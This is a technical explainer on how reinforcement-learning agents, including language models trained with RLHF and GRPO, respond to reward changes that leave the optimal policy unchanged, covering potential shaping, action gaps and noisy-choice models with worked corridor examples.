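# How trained policies respond to reward changes that leave the best policy unchanged

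## How a reward signal becomes a policy

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, called an agent, on numerical feedback. The agent acts in an environment, a reward function assigns numbers called rewards to its actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Many different reward functions make the same behaviour best. An ideal optimiser would behave identically under all of them, but trained agents often do not.

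*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) introduces the basics with a vertical corridor of three cells. The agent moves up or down one cell at a time, and the episode ends when it leaves at either end. Under the goal-only reward, leaving at the bottom earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so the best policy is to go down from every cell. Now suppose the designer also gives a reward of 0.8 for leaving at the top, which makes a two-exit reward. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, so from the top cell, the bottom exit is worth 0.81 and the top exit is worth 0.8. Going down is still best from every cell, but from the top cell the margin is only 0.01.

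An agent that already goes down from the two lower cells and picks up or down at random in the top one has one choice left to learn. After a hundred training steps on that choice alone, with the same gradient method and step size, the agent goes down from the top cell with probability 0.99 under the goal-only reward and 0.62 under the two-exit reward. Under the two-exit reward, it leaves by the wrong exit in more than a third of episodes.

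So the best policy alone does not determine what training produces. What else in the reward matters, and can we predict its effect from the reward and the learning rule?

### States, values and action gaps

A state is the situation the agent is in (in the corridor, the cell it occupies), and an action is one of the moves available to it there. A transition is a triple (s, a, s′) made up of the state, the action, and the state that follows. In the corridor the action determines the next state, but in general it determines only the probability of each possible next state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines the reward over the whole transition, as R(s, a, s′), so that it can depend on where an action led.

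The return is the sum of the rewards along a course of events, with later ones shrunk by a discount γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, three moves down from the top cell give 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V(s) is the expected return from state s under that policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

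An optimal policy has the highest expected return that any policy can reach. There may be several, but they all share the same Q-values, written Q\*, which satisfy an equation that looks one step ahead:

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The action gap of a state is the Q\*-value of its best action minus that of its second-best. The numbers for the corridor are as follows.

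| Cell | Down | Up, goal-only | Gap, goal-only | Up, two-exit | Gap, two-exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.171 | 0.729 | 0.171 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The second reward function leaves every best action unchanged and shrinks one gap by a factor of 81. Switching to it is an optimum-preserving change, meaning a change to the reward function after which exactly the same policies are optimal in the given environment. The environment includes the discount and the transitions, so whether a change preserves the optimum can depend on them. At γ = 0.8, for example, the walk down from the top cell would be worth only 0.64, and the same extra reward of 0.8 at the top exit would change the best policy. Skalse and colleagues catalogue the reward changes that are optimum-preserving.

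### Learning values

One family of training methods estimates Q-values and derives the policy from them. Q-learning is the standard case. It keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action, and after every transition it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the difference between a fresh estimate and the old one. The fresh estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The update moves the entry a fraction η of the way towards the fresh estimate, where η is the step size. If the next state ends the episode, the fresh estimate is the reward alone.

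The agent also needs a way of choosing actions while its table is still wrong. Under ε-greedy exploration it takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and a random action with probability ε. Murphy notes that the table converges to Q\* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. That guarantee holds for any reward function, but it does not cover how long convergence takes.

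Murphy's worked run of the goal-only corridor uses η = 1 and starts with all estimates at zero. In the first episode, the agent wanders until it reaches the goal, which sets the estimate for "down" in the bottom cell to 1. The second episode sets the estimate for "down" in the middle cell to 0.9, and the third sets it to 0.81 in the top cell. Value spreads back from the reward one transition at a time, so if every episode starts in the top cell, the agent must move down from that cell at least three times before its estimate for "down" there reaches 0.81.

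Those three moves can take much longer under the two-exit reward than under the goal-only reward. Under the goal-only reward, both estimates in the top cell stay at zero in the meantime, so an agent that breaks ties at random goes down on half its visits and needs six visits on average. Under the two-exit reward, if the first episode happens to end at the top, the estimate for "up" immediately jumps to 0.8 and "up" becomes the greedy action. With ε = 0.1, the agent then goes down on only one visit in twenty, and the three moves take sixty visits on average. The update that raises the estimate for "down" to 0.81 also makes "down" the greedy action.

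### Learning the policy directly

Policy gradient methods do without a table of values and adjust the action probabilities themselves. The usual form is a softmax policy. Each action in each state has a score θ(s, a), and the probability of the action is

π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ exp θ(s, a′)

with the sum running over all actions in the state. In larger problems a neural network computes the scores. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this family, runs an episode and then changes the parameters by

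θ ← θ + η Σₖ γᵏ (Gₖ − b(sₖ)) ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Here Gₖ is the return from step k onwards, and ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action taken at step k more probable. So when an action is followed by a high return, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it, in proportion to that return.

The term b(s) is a baseline, a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged because the action probabilities in a state always sum to one, so the effects of a uniform bonus on the different actions cancel on average. The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. In the top cell under the two-exit reward, the return is 0.81 for "down" and 0.8 for "up". Without a baseline, whichever action the agent samples gets a large push upwards, and the preference for "down" emerges only after many pushes have nearly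 cancelled. A common choice is b(s) = V(s), which turns the bracket into an estimate of the advantage. When the two actions are equally likely, V is 0.805, and the pushes shrink to +0.005 for "down" and −0.005 for "up".

The opening case needs only one more line of algebra. If p is the probability of going down from the top cell, the average REINFORCE update raises the score of "down" by

η p (1 − p) × (return after "down" − return after "up")

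and lowers the score of "up" by the same amount. The last factor is the action gap, since the agent already acts optimally further down. At even odds with η = 1, the first step is 0.2025 under the goal-only reward and 0.0025 under the two-exit reward. A hundred such average steps give the probabilities of 0.99 and 0.62. The factor p(1 − p) also slows learning when an action is already very rare or very common, and this happens under any reward function.

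### Language models

A language model fits the same scheme. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) defines the state as the prompt plus the text generated so far, an action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and every reward before the final token as zero. Because only the finished answer gets a reward, we can also treat the whole answer as a single action. A prompt is then like the top cell of the corridor, with an enormous number of exits.

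In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network, called the reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers that people have ranked and fit the reward model so that its scores reproduce the rankings. For mathematics and similar tasks, an automatic checker can supply the reward instead. The checker in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference solution and 0 otherwise.

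Training usually adds a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the reference policy. For a prompt x and answers y, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective as the average over prompts of

expected r(x, y) − λ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the current policy, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises it. The penalty helps to preserve what the model learned earlier, but it also changes which policy is optimal. The policy that maximises the whole objective balances high reward against closeness to the reference, and that balance depends on how large the reward differences are relative to λ. A reward change can therefore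 shift the maximiser of the penalised objective even when the highest-reward answers stay the same.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, and it comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice relied on PPO, a policy gradient method that trains a second large network to estimate the baseline. GRPO replaces that network with a sample. For each question the current model writes a group of answers (64 in the original work), the reward model or checker scores them as r₁, …, r_G, and each answer receives the group-normalised advantage

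Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update uses the same Âᵢ for every token of answer i, raising the tokens' probabilities when Âᵢ is positive and lowering them when it is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion since the answer was sampled.

Suppose a checker passes two answers out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every numerator is zero, so the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The denominator is also zero, so implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to it.

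Dividing by the standard deviation means that the reward change that held REINFORCE to 0.62 in the corridor would make almost no difference to GRPO. If we treat the top cell as a prompt with two possible answers, and a group contains four of each, the goal-only reward gives four returns of 0.81 and four of 0, while the two-exit reward gives four of 0.81 and four of 0.8. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, or very nearly so if the denominator includes the small constant.

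This rescaling does not affect the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* adds the penalty directly to the loss, whereas the usual PPO recipe subtracts it from the reward, so the penalty's weight in GRPO does not depend on the spread of rewards in the group. Some later variants, including *AgentMath*, drop the penalty.

### Optimum, path and stopping point

A change to the reward can act on three different objects, and arguments about whether a change "matters" often run them together.

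The set of optimal policies depends on the reward function, the transitions and the discount, not on the learning algorithm. One can therefore calculate whether a reward change preserves the set.

The path of learning is the sequence of policies that the agent passes through during training. It depends on the reward, the update rule, the starting policy, the step size and random sampling. The corridor's two reward functions have the same optimal policy, but their effect on the path depends on the algorithm. REINFORCE passes through the same policies at very different speeds, Q-learning spends a long time favouring the wrong exit, and GRPO learns in practically the same way with either reward. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for language models in an idealised setting where every answer has its own adjustable score. They show that a reward model can rank all answers correctly and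 still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to the answers the model is likely to produce.

The stopping point is the policy that training ends with, and it is the one people use. In the corridor, the probability of going down from the top cell reaches 0.99 after about 65 steps of REINFORCE's average update under the goal-only reward, and after about 5,400 under the two-exit reward. After 10,000 steps, the two agents would be almost the same, but after 100, one would have learned the task and the other would have barely started. More training does not always close such a gap, because when several policies are equally good, two training paths can end at different ones and stay there.

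## Which reward changes leave the best policy unchanged

We can check whether a reward change preserves the optimal policies by computing Q\* before and after the change and comparing the best actions in every state. This requires the transition probabilities, which designers often do not know. For some kinds of change, we can find the answer algebraically without them.

### Scaling and constants

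Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every return by c. All Q\*-values and action gaps are multiplied by c too, so their order stays the same. If the goal in the corridor gives a reward of 10 instead of 1, the gap in the top cell goes from 0.81 to 8.1, and "down" is still best. A negative c would reverse the order of the returns, and c = 0 would make them all equal.

Adding a constant c to every reward is equally harmless in a task that never ends. Whatever the agent does, its return rises by

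c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 per step adds 10 to the value of every policy. The action gaps do not change, because every action's value rises by the same amount.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add rewards for progress, since an agent that gets no reward until it reaches the goal may take a long time to find it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies when such extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The usual danger is that the agent can go in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly. Klassen (2016), in a lecture of the same name about the paper, illustrates this with a bicycle on a short row of positions. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move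 back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 from every round trip, and its best policy is to go back and forth forever without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had this problem with a more complicated simulated bicycle. They rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

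Ng and colleagues avoid the loop by making the agent pay back the bonus when it retreats. They give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, the change adds 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back. These cancel over a round trip, so its total reward is still −2.

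The theorem is that R and R′ have the same optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities. The shortest proof adds up the extra rewards along a course of events s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on. Over three steps they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears twice, with the same power of γ and opposite signs, so it cancels. Over N steps the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

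The same sum, started from any state s, gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every policy, optimal or not. The shift is the same for all actions in a state, so advantages and action gaps keep their exact size. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too. The result is older than its usual citation, and *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces it to Porteus (1975).

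Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single transitions around a loop can carry positive shaping rewards. These rewards cancel in the sum, so a policy cannot raise its total by looping. Bahrpeyma also reviews an extension by Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in which the potential changes during training. The sum still cancels if the potential added on arriving in a state is the same value subtracted on leaving it.

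The constant bonus is a special case of potential shaping. If we set Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = (1 − γ) × c/(1 − γ) = c. For example, in a continuing task with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 per step is the same as shaping with a potential of −10 in every state.

A more useful choice is Φ(s) = V\*(s), the value of the state under an optimal policy. In the goal-only corridor, these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from top to bottom, and 0 once the agent has left. After shaping, every move down earns 0, while the moves up earn −0.81, −0.171 and −0.19, which are the negatives of the action gaps. An agent that maximizes only its next reward would therefore act optimally.

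### When episodes end

The proof discarded γᴺΦ(s_N) by letting N grow without limit. An episode that stops after N steps keeps this term in its return, and the agent's choices affect when and where the episode stops.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The reward is 0 for reaching the first and 100 for reaching the second, but a careless designer has assigned them potentials of 1000 and 10. From a state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent should now prefer the first state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109.

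The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, so that the last transition cancels the shaping reward the agent has accumulated. Skalse and colleagues include this condition in their definition of potential shaping. Grześ stresses that it also applies when a time limit ends an episode. The state where the episode ends then has zero potential for that episode, but it can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final transition instead, but that still leaves a term, γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}), from the state one step earlier.

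A constant bonus of c per step can change the best policy for the same reason. It corresponds to a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, including terminal states, where the potential should be zero. The bonus adds Nc to the return of an undiscounted episode of N steps, so a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones.

In the goal-only corridor, adding a constant c to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged if c is between about −0.47 and 1/9. Staying inside forever is worth 10c, while leaving from the bottom cell is worth 1 + c, so above 1/9 the best policy is never to leave. From the top cell, walking down is worth 0.81 + 2.71c, while leaving immediately by the wrong exit is worth c, so below about −0.47 the agent should take the wrong exit.

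Some tasks have no such margin. Klassen describes a gridworld from the experiments of Ng and colleagues, where the agent starts in the corner opposite the goal. Each step gives a reward of -1 and there is no discounting, so a policy's value is minus the expected number of steps it takes. If we add 1 to every reward, all rewards become zero and wandering aimlessly is as good as walking to the goal. If we add 2, each step gives a reward of 1 and the best policies avoid the goal.

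Adding a constant to the reward at every step of an episodic task leaves the best policy unchanged if every episode has the same length. When we treat a language model's whole answer as a single action, each episode has one step, so a fixed bonus per answer doesn't change which answer is best, but a fixed bonus per token would favour long answers.

### What is safe when the dynamics are unknown

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. They write in their abstract that, apart from adding potential differences and positive scaling, "any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies" unless we assume more about the environment. So a designer who does not know the transition probabilities must use only these transformations to guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

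Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, define an extra reward F as optimality-preserving if R and R + F have the same optimal policies for every reward function R, in every environment consistent with what the designer knows about possible transitions. The converse holds because F must work for every R, including R = 0, for which every policy is optimal.

When R is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, and adding F has to leave them equally good. Suppose two courses of events from the same state collected different totals of F. Then in an environment where the agent could choose between them, one would be better than the other. So the total can depend only on the starting state, and we can write it as −Φ(s). The total from s is also the reward of the first transition plus γ times the total from s′:

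−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′)

Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. Jenner and colleagues call such an F conservative, after force fields in physics in which the energy needed to move an object depends only on where it starts and ends.

The argument works only if the agent can choose between the two courses of events. Ng and colleagues ensured this by assuming complete transition dynamics, according to the notes in *Reward Shaping*. Jenner and colleagues assume less. They allow the designer to know that some transitions are impossible, provided that different actions could lead to any two possible successors of a state.

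A reward change that is not potential shaping can still preserve the best policy in a particular environment. The bonus of 0.8 for leaving the corridor at the top does so, but only in combination with the reward of 1 at the bottom and the discount of 0.9. In a corridor with no other reward, the same bonus would make the top exit the only one worth taking. A designer who knows the environment and the original reward can therefore safely make many changes that would be risky without that knowledge. Bahrpeyma describes a growing literature on these wider classes of changes, prompted in large part by exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for visiting unfamiliar states and do not naturally take the potential form.

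### Moving reward between successors

When an action has several possible successors, next-state redistribution changes the rewards for reaching them while keeping the action's expected reward fixed:

expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) = expected value of R₁(s, a, s′), for every s and a

Suppose a move leads to the intended cell with probability 0.8 and to a neighbouring one with probability 0.2, and the reward is 1 either way. Changing the reward to 0 for the intended cell and 5 for the neighbour keeps the expected reward the same, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1. Q\* depends on rewards only through their expected value, so it stays exactly the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only changes that preserve Q\* are next-state redistributions, which can alter the reward for each next state but keep the expected reward of every move the same. These include any change to the reward of transitions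 that never occur.

Whether redistributing reward leaves the best policy unchanged depends on the transition probabilities. If the chance of slipping into the neighbouring cell rises to 0.3, the new reward averages 1.5, compared with 1 for the old reward. That difference may be enough to change the best action, which matters for agents that move to a new environment.

### The full class

None of these changes produces the corridor's two-exit reward. Scaling multiplies all action gaps by the same factor, and shaping and redistribution don't change the gaps, but the bonus at the top exit shrinks one gap and leaves the other two unchanged.

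Skalse and colleagues define a class that contains every change with the same optimal policies. R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ, with one number for each state, such that

expected value of [ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁.

We can use the definition to construct rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. We choose any numbers Ψ(s), with zero at terminal states, and give each optimal action an expected reward of Ψ(s) minus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state. Every other action can have any expected reward below the value this formula gives for that action. In the corridor, we could set Ψ to zero everywhere, give moves down a reward of 0, and give moves up a reward of −0.001 in one cell and −1,000 in another. Setting Ψ = V\* allows the two-exit reward.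 From the top cell, the reward for leaving at the top can be anything below 0.81, and it is 0.8.

The recipe works because Ψ becomes the new optimal value function. At least one action in each state reaches equality and none exceeds it, so

Ψ(s) = max over a of the expected value of [ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ]

This is the equation for optimal values under R₂, and it has only one solution when γ is below 1. So Ψ(s) is the best value the agent can reach from s under R₂, and the actions that reach it are the ones that were optimal under R₁. Conversely, if R₁ and R₂ share their optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ satisfies the definition, so the definition covers every reward change that keeps the optimal actions the same.

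In the corridor, this class gives the designer more free choices than shaping does. There are two moves in each of three cells, so a reward function consists of six numbers. Potential shaping has three free choices, one potential per cell, and scaling adds a fourth. The general transformation has six, which are three values of Ψ and three action gaps, and each gap can be any positive number.

When every state has a single best action, any small enough change to the rewards leaves those actions best. If no reward moves by more than ε, no Q\*-value moves by more than ε/(1 − γ), so the best actions stay the same as long as, in every state, the best action's Q\*-value exceeds the second-best's by more than 2ε/(1 − γ). In the goal-only corridor, this means each reward can change independently by up to about 0.0085. If two actions are exactly tied for best, even the slightest change to the reward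 for one of them can break the tie.

Skalse and colleagues express the result as a limit on what can be inferred from behaviour (their Theorem 3.2). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. If the agent is optimal and takes every optimal action with nonzero probability, its policy determines the reward function only up to optimality-preserving transformations. The condition about taking every optimal action matters because any policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell described this ambiguity in 2000 for rewards that depend only on the current state.

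An ideal agent in the corridor therefore behaves the same way under the goal-only reward and the two-exit reward. A REINFORCE agent learns faster under one than the other, so an observer could tell the rewards apart by watching it train.

### Changes that preserve only the order of single rewards

Unlike scaling, applying an increasing function to every reward can change the best policy when an agent acts over several steps. Such an agent compares sums of discounted rewards, and an increasing function can change the order of those sums. For a single choice between fixed rewards, the best policy stays the same because the largest reward stays the largest.

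Suppose we replace each reward in the two-exit corridor with its square root. The bottom exit still gives a reward of 1, the top exit now gives 0.894, and everything else gives 0. The rewards stay in the same order, but the best move from the top cell is now up, because the bottom exit is still worth only 0.81 from there.

Increasing transformations of the reward can also change the best policy when there is only one step, if rewards are random. Suppose one action pays 0.6 for certain and another pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The certain reward is better because the gamble averages only 0.5. If we square the rewards, the certain reward falls to 0.36 while the gamble still averages 0.5, so the gamble is better. Skalse and colleagues note that increasing transformations do not always preserve the optimum, even if they map zero to zero. Even noiseless rankings of stretches of behaviour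 can therefore contain too little information to recover the best policy.

### Four meanings of "unchanged"

Claims that a change "does not affect the optimal policy" can mean four different things.

One meaning is that the change is optimum-preserving in the given environment, as the switch to the two-exit reward is.

A designer who does not know the dynamics needs a reward change that preserves the set of optimal policies under any transition probabilities. Scaling and potential shaping do this, but redistribution generally does not.

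A third meaning requires the reward change to preserve the ranking of all policies, including bad ones. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and next-state redistribution. The two-exit reward ranks some policies differently from the goal-only reward. For example, one policy goes down from the top and bottom cells but picks a direction at random in the middle cell. Starting from the top, it is worth about 0.68 under either reward. A policy that exits at the top immediately is worth 0 under the goal-only reward and 0.8 under the two-exit reward, so the ranking of the two policies reverses.

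In the weakest sense, the old optimal policy is still optimal, but other policies are now optimal too. If the top exit gave a reward of 0.81 instead of 0.8, going down from every cell would still be optimal, but so would leaving at the top from the top cell. Setting every reward in the gridworld to zero is the extreme case, because every policy is then optimal. These changes are not optimum-preserving, because an ideal optimiser may now do something that used to be a mistake.

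| Change | Same optimal policies here | Same optimal policies under any dynamics | Same ranking of all policies here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant, continuing discounted task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Potential shaping, zero at terminal states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Next-state redistribution | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Any other optimality-preserving transformation | Yes | Not in general | No |
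| Constant, episodes of varying length | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |
| Increasing function of each reward | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |

Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, because practical algorithms often do not reach the best one. An imperfect agent may still behave differently when the ranking is identical. For example, scaling the reward by a positive constant preserves the ranking in every environment, but it changes a Boltzmann policy, which picks better actions more often the larger their advantage.

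## What models of noisy choice predict

A Boltzmann policy takes the best action only some of the time, and how often depends on the sizes of the rewards, so scaling the reward changes the policy. The Boltzmann policy is one of several models of noisy choice, in which the agent knows the values of its actions but chooses worse ones with some probability. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that an agent with perfectly learned values can still behave suboptimally if it does not act on them. They call an agent boundedly rational if it does not always take the value-maximising action. Four common models explain these lapses differently, so the reward changes that affect behaviour differ from model to model.

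### Trembles

In the simplest model, a mistake is a random slip that has nothing to do with the stakes. The agent still follows the ε-greedy rule after training, so with n actions its probabilities are

π(best) = 1 − ε + ε/n

π(any other action) = ε/n

An ε-greedy agent chooses uniformly at random among all actions with probability ε and takes the best action otherwise. A reward change that leaves the best action the same therefore has no effect on how often the agent takes each action. With three actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the best action 93.3% of the time, whether the second-best is almost as good or worthless.

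This holds only if the agent ranks actions by Q\*, which assumes perfect play from the next step on. An agent that accounts for its own future slips can respond to the same reward change. In the two-exit corridor with ε = 0.1, slips delay the walk down from the top cell and reduce its value from 0.81 to about 0.794. The top exit is worth 0.8, so this agent should leave there. Under the goal-only reward, it should still go down.

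### Errors in judging values

In the Boltzmann model, large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The policy is

π(a | s) = exp(βA\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βA\*(s, a′))

where A\* is the advantage under optimal play and β is the inverse temperature. Using Q\* instead of A\* gives the same policy, because the difference between them is the same for every action in a state. The ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(β × the difference in their values). At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play.

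Errors of judgement can produce this policy. Economists call the general model quantal response, which *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) defines as adding random noise to each action's payoff and then choosing the action with the highest noisy payoff. If each action's noise is an independent draw from an extreme value distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side, the choice frequencies follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, which is 0.26 at β = 5. Noise of that size often reverses the ranking of two actions whose payoffs differ by 0.1, but rarely does so when they differ by 1.

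Suppose an agent with β = 5 makes a single choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The exponentials of β times each reward are 148.4, 90.0 and 1, so it takes the best action with probability 148.4/239.4, or 62%. If the second reward falls from 0.9 to 0, the probability rises to 148.4/150.4, or 98.7%. Now suppose one action is worth 1 and a hundred are worth 0. The action gap is still 1, but the probability of the best action is only 148.4/248.4, or 60%, because each of the hundred bad actions has a probability of about 0.4%.

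The agents with the first and third sets of rewards make mistakes about equally often, but the mistakes are much worse under the third set. Qian and colleagues measure the loss from a choice as the Q\*-value of the best action minus that of the action taken. This loss averages 0.04 for the first set and 0.40 for the third.

*Computational Models of Human Decision-Making with Application to the Internet of Everything* (2020) notes that optimal choices become less likely when the difference between actions or the payoffs themselves shrink. In the Boltzmann model, shrinking the payoffs has this effect because it shrinks the differences between them. If we divide the rewards 1, 0.9 and 0 by ten, the agent takes the best action 39% of the time, compared with 99.3% if we multiply them by ten. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same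 effect as multiplying β by ten.

*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) describes β as a measure of how accurately an agent can judge its options after limited experience. In that case, β should rise as the agent learns, and the effect of a reward change should fade. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) instead describes β as a resource parameter. If the agent's resources are fixed, the effect should persist.

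### A cost for precision

A Boltzmann agent values each action as if it would play perfectly afterwards, although it will go on making mistakes. A maximum causal entropy agent allows for its own randomness. It maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards plus 1/β times the entropy of its choice at each step. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over its actions, from zero when it always takes the same action to log n when it chooses uniformly among n actions. The agent therefore loses some of the entropy bonus when it favours particular actions. We can interpret this loss as the effort of computing which action is best.

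The solution has the Boltzmann form, but with a soft Q-function in place of Q\*:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ_soft(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ_soft(s, a′))

Q_soft(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_soft(s′, a′)) ]

The expression (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ), summed over actions, replaces the maximum in the equation for Q\*. With two actions worth 1 each and β = 5, it equals 1.14 instead of 1, because the agent can collect the entropy bonus by choosing evenly between them.

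In a single choice with no later steps, Q_soft is the expected reward, so this policy is the same as the Boltzmann policy. An observer therefore cannot tell from one such choice whether an agent misjudges values or avoids the effort of choosing precisely. The two policies differ over several steps. The table gives the probability of going down in each cell of the corridor at β = 5, with nothing counted after the episode ends.

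| Cell | Boltzmann, goal-only | Boltzmann, two-exit | Maximum entropy, goal-only | Maximum entropy, two-exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 98.3% | 51.2% | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Middle | 70.2% | 70.2% | 65.0% | 57.5% |
| Bottom | 72.1% | 72.1% | 50.0% | 45.3% |

The bonus at the top exit changes the Boltzmann policy only in the top cell, where the action gap shrinks, but it changes the maximum entropy policy in every cell. A second good exit raises the soft value of the top cell, which makes going up from the middle cell more attractive and in turn changes the policy in the bottom cell. The agent now goes up from the bottom cell more often than down, because it collects more entropy bonuses by staying in the corridor longer.

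### A cost for leaving a default

Language-model training often penalises distance from a reference policy, so here the default is the earlier model's behaviour. For a single choice, the KL-regularised optimum is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call the right-hand side π°. For any policy π, substituting π° into the objective gives

expected reward − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref) = λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π°)

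The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π°. For two answers a and b, the formula becomes

log [π(a)/π(b)] = log [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + (r(a) − r(b))/λ

The reference policy makes some answers more likely than others at the start, but a higher reward can outweigh that difference. A smaller λ gives the reward more weight. If the reference policy is uniform, the resulting policy is a Boltzmann policy with β = 1/λ.

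The next table compares the probability of the best action under three models. In the last column, λ is 0.2, and the reference gives the best action a probability of 1% and splits the rest equally among the other actions.

| Rewards | Trembles, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann, β = 5 | KL-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 93.3% | 62.0% | 3.2% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 93.3% | 98.7% | 60.0% |
| 1 and a hundred zeros | 90.1% | 59.7% | 60.0% |
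| 10, 9, 0 | 93.3% | 99.3% | 75.0% |

In the first row, the KL-regularised policy nearly always takes the action worth 0.9, because that action's reward is only slightly below the best and the reference policy takes it about fifty times as often as the best action. The best action becomes the most likely one only when λ is below about 0.026.

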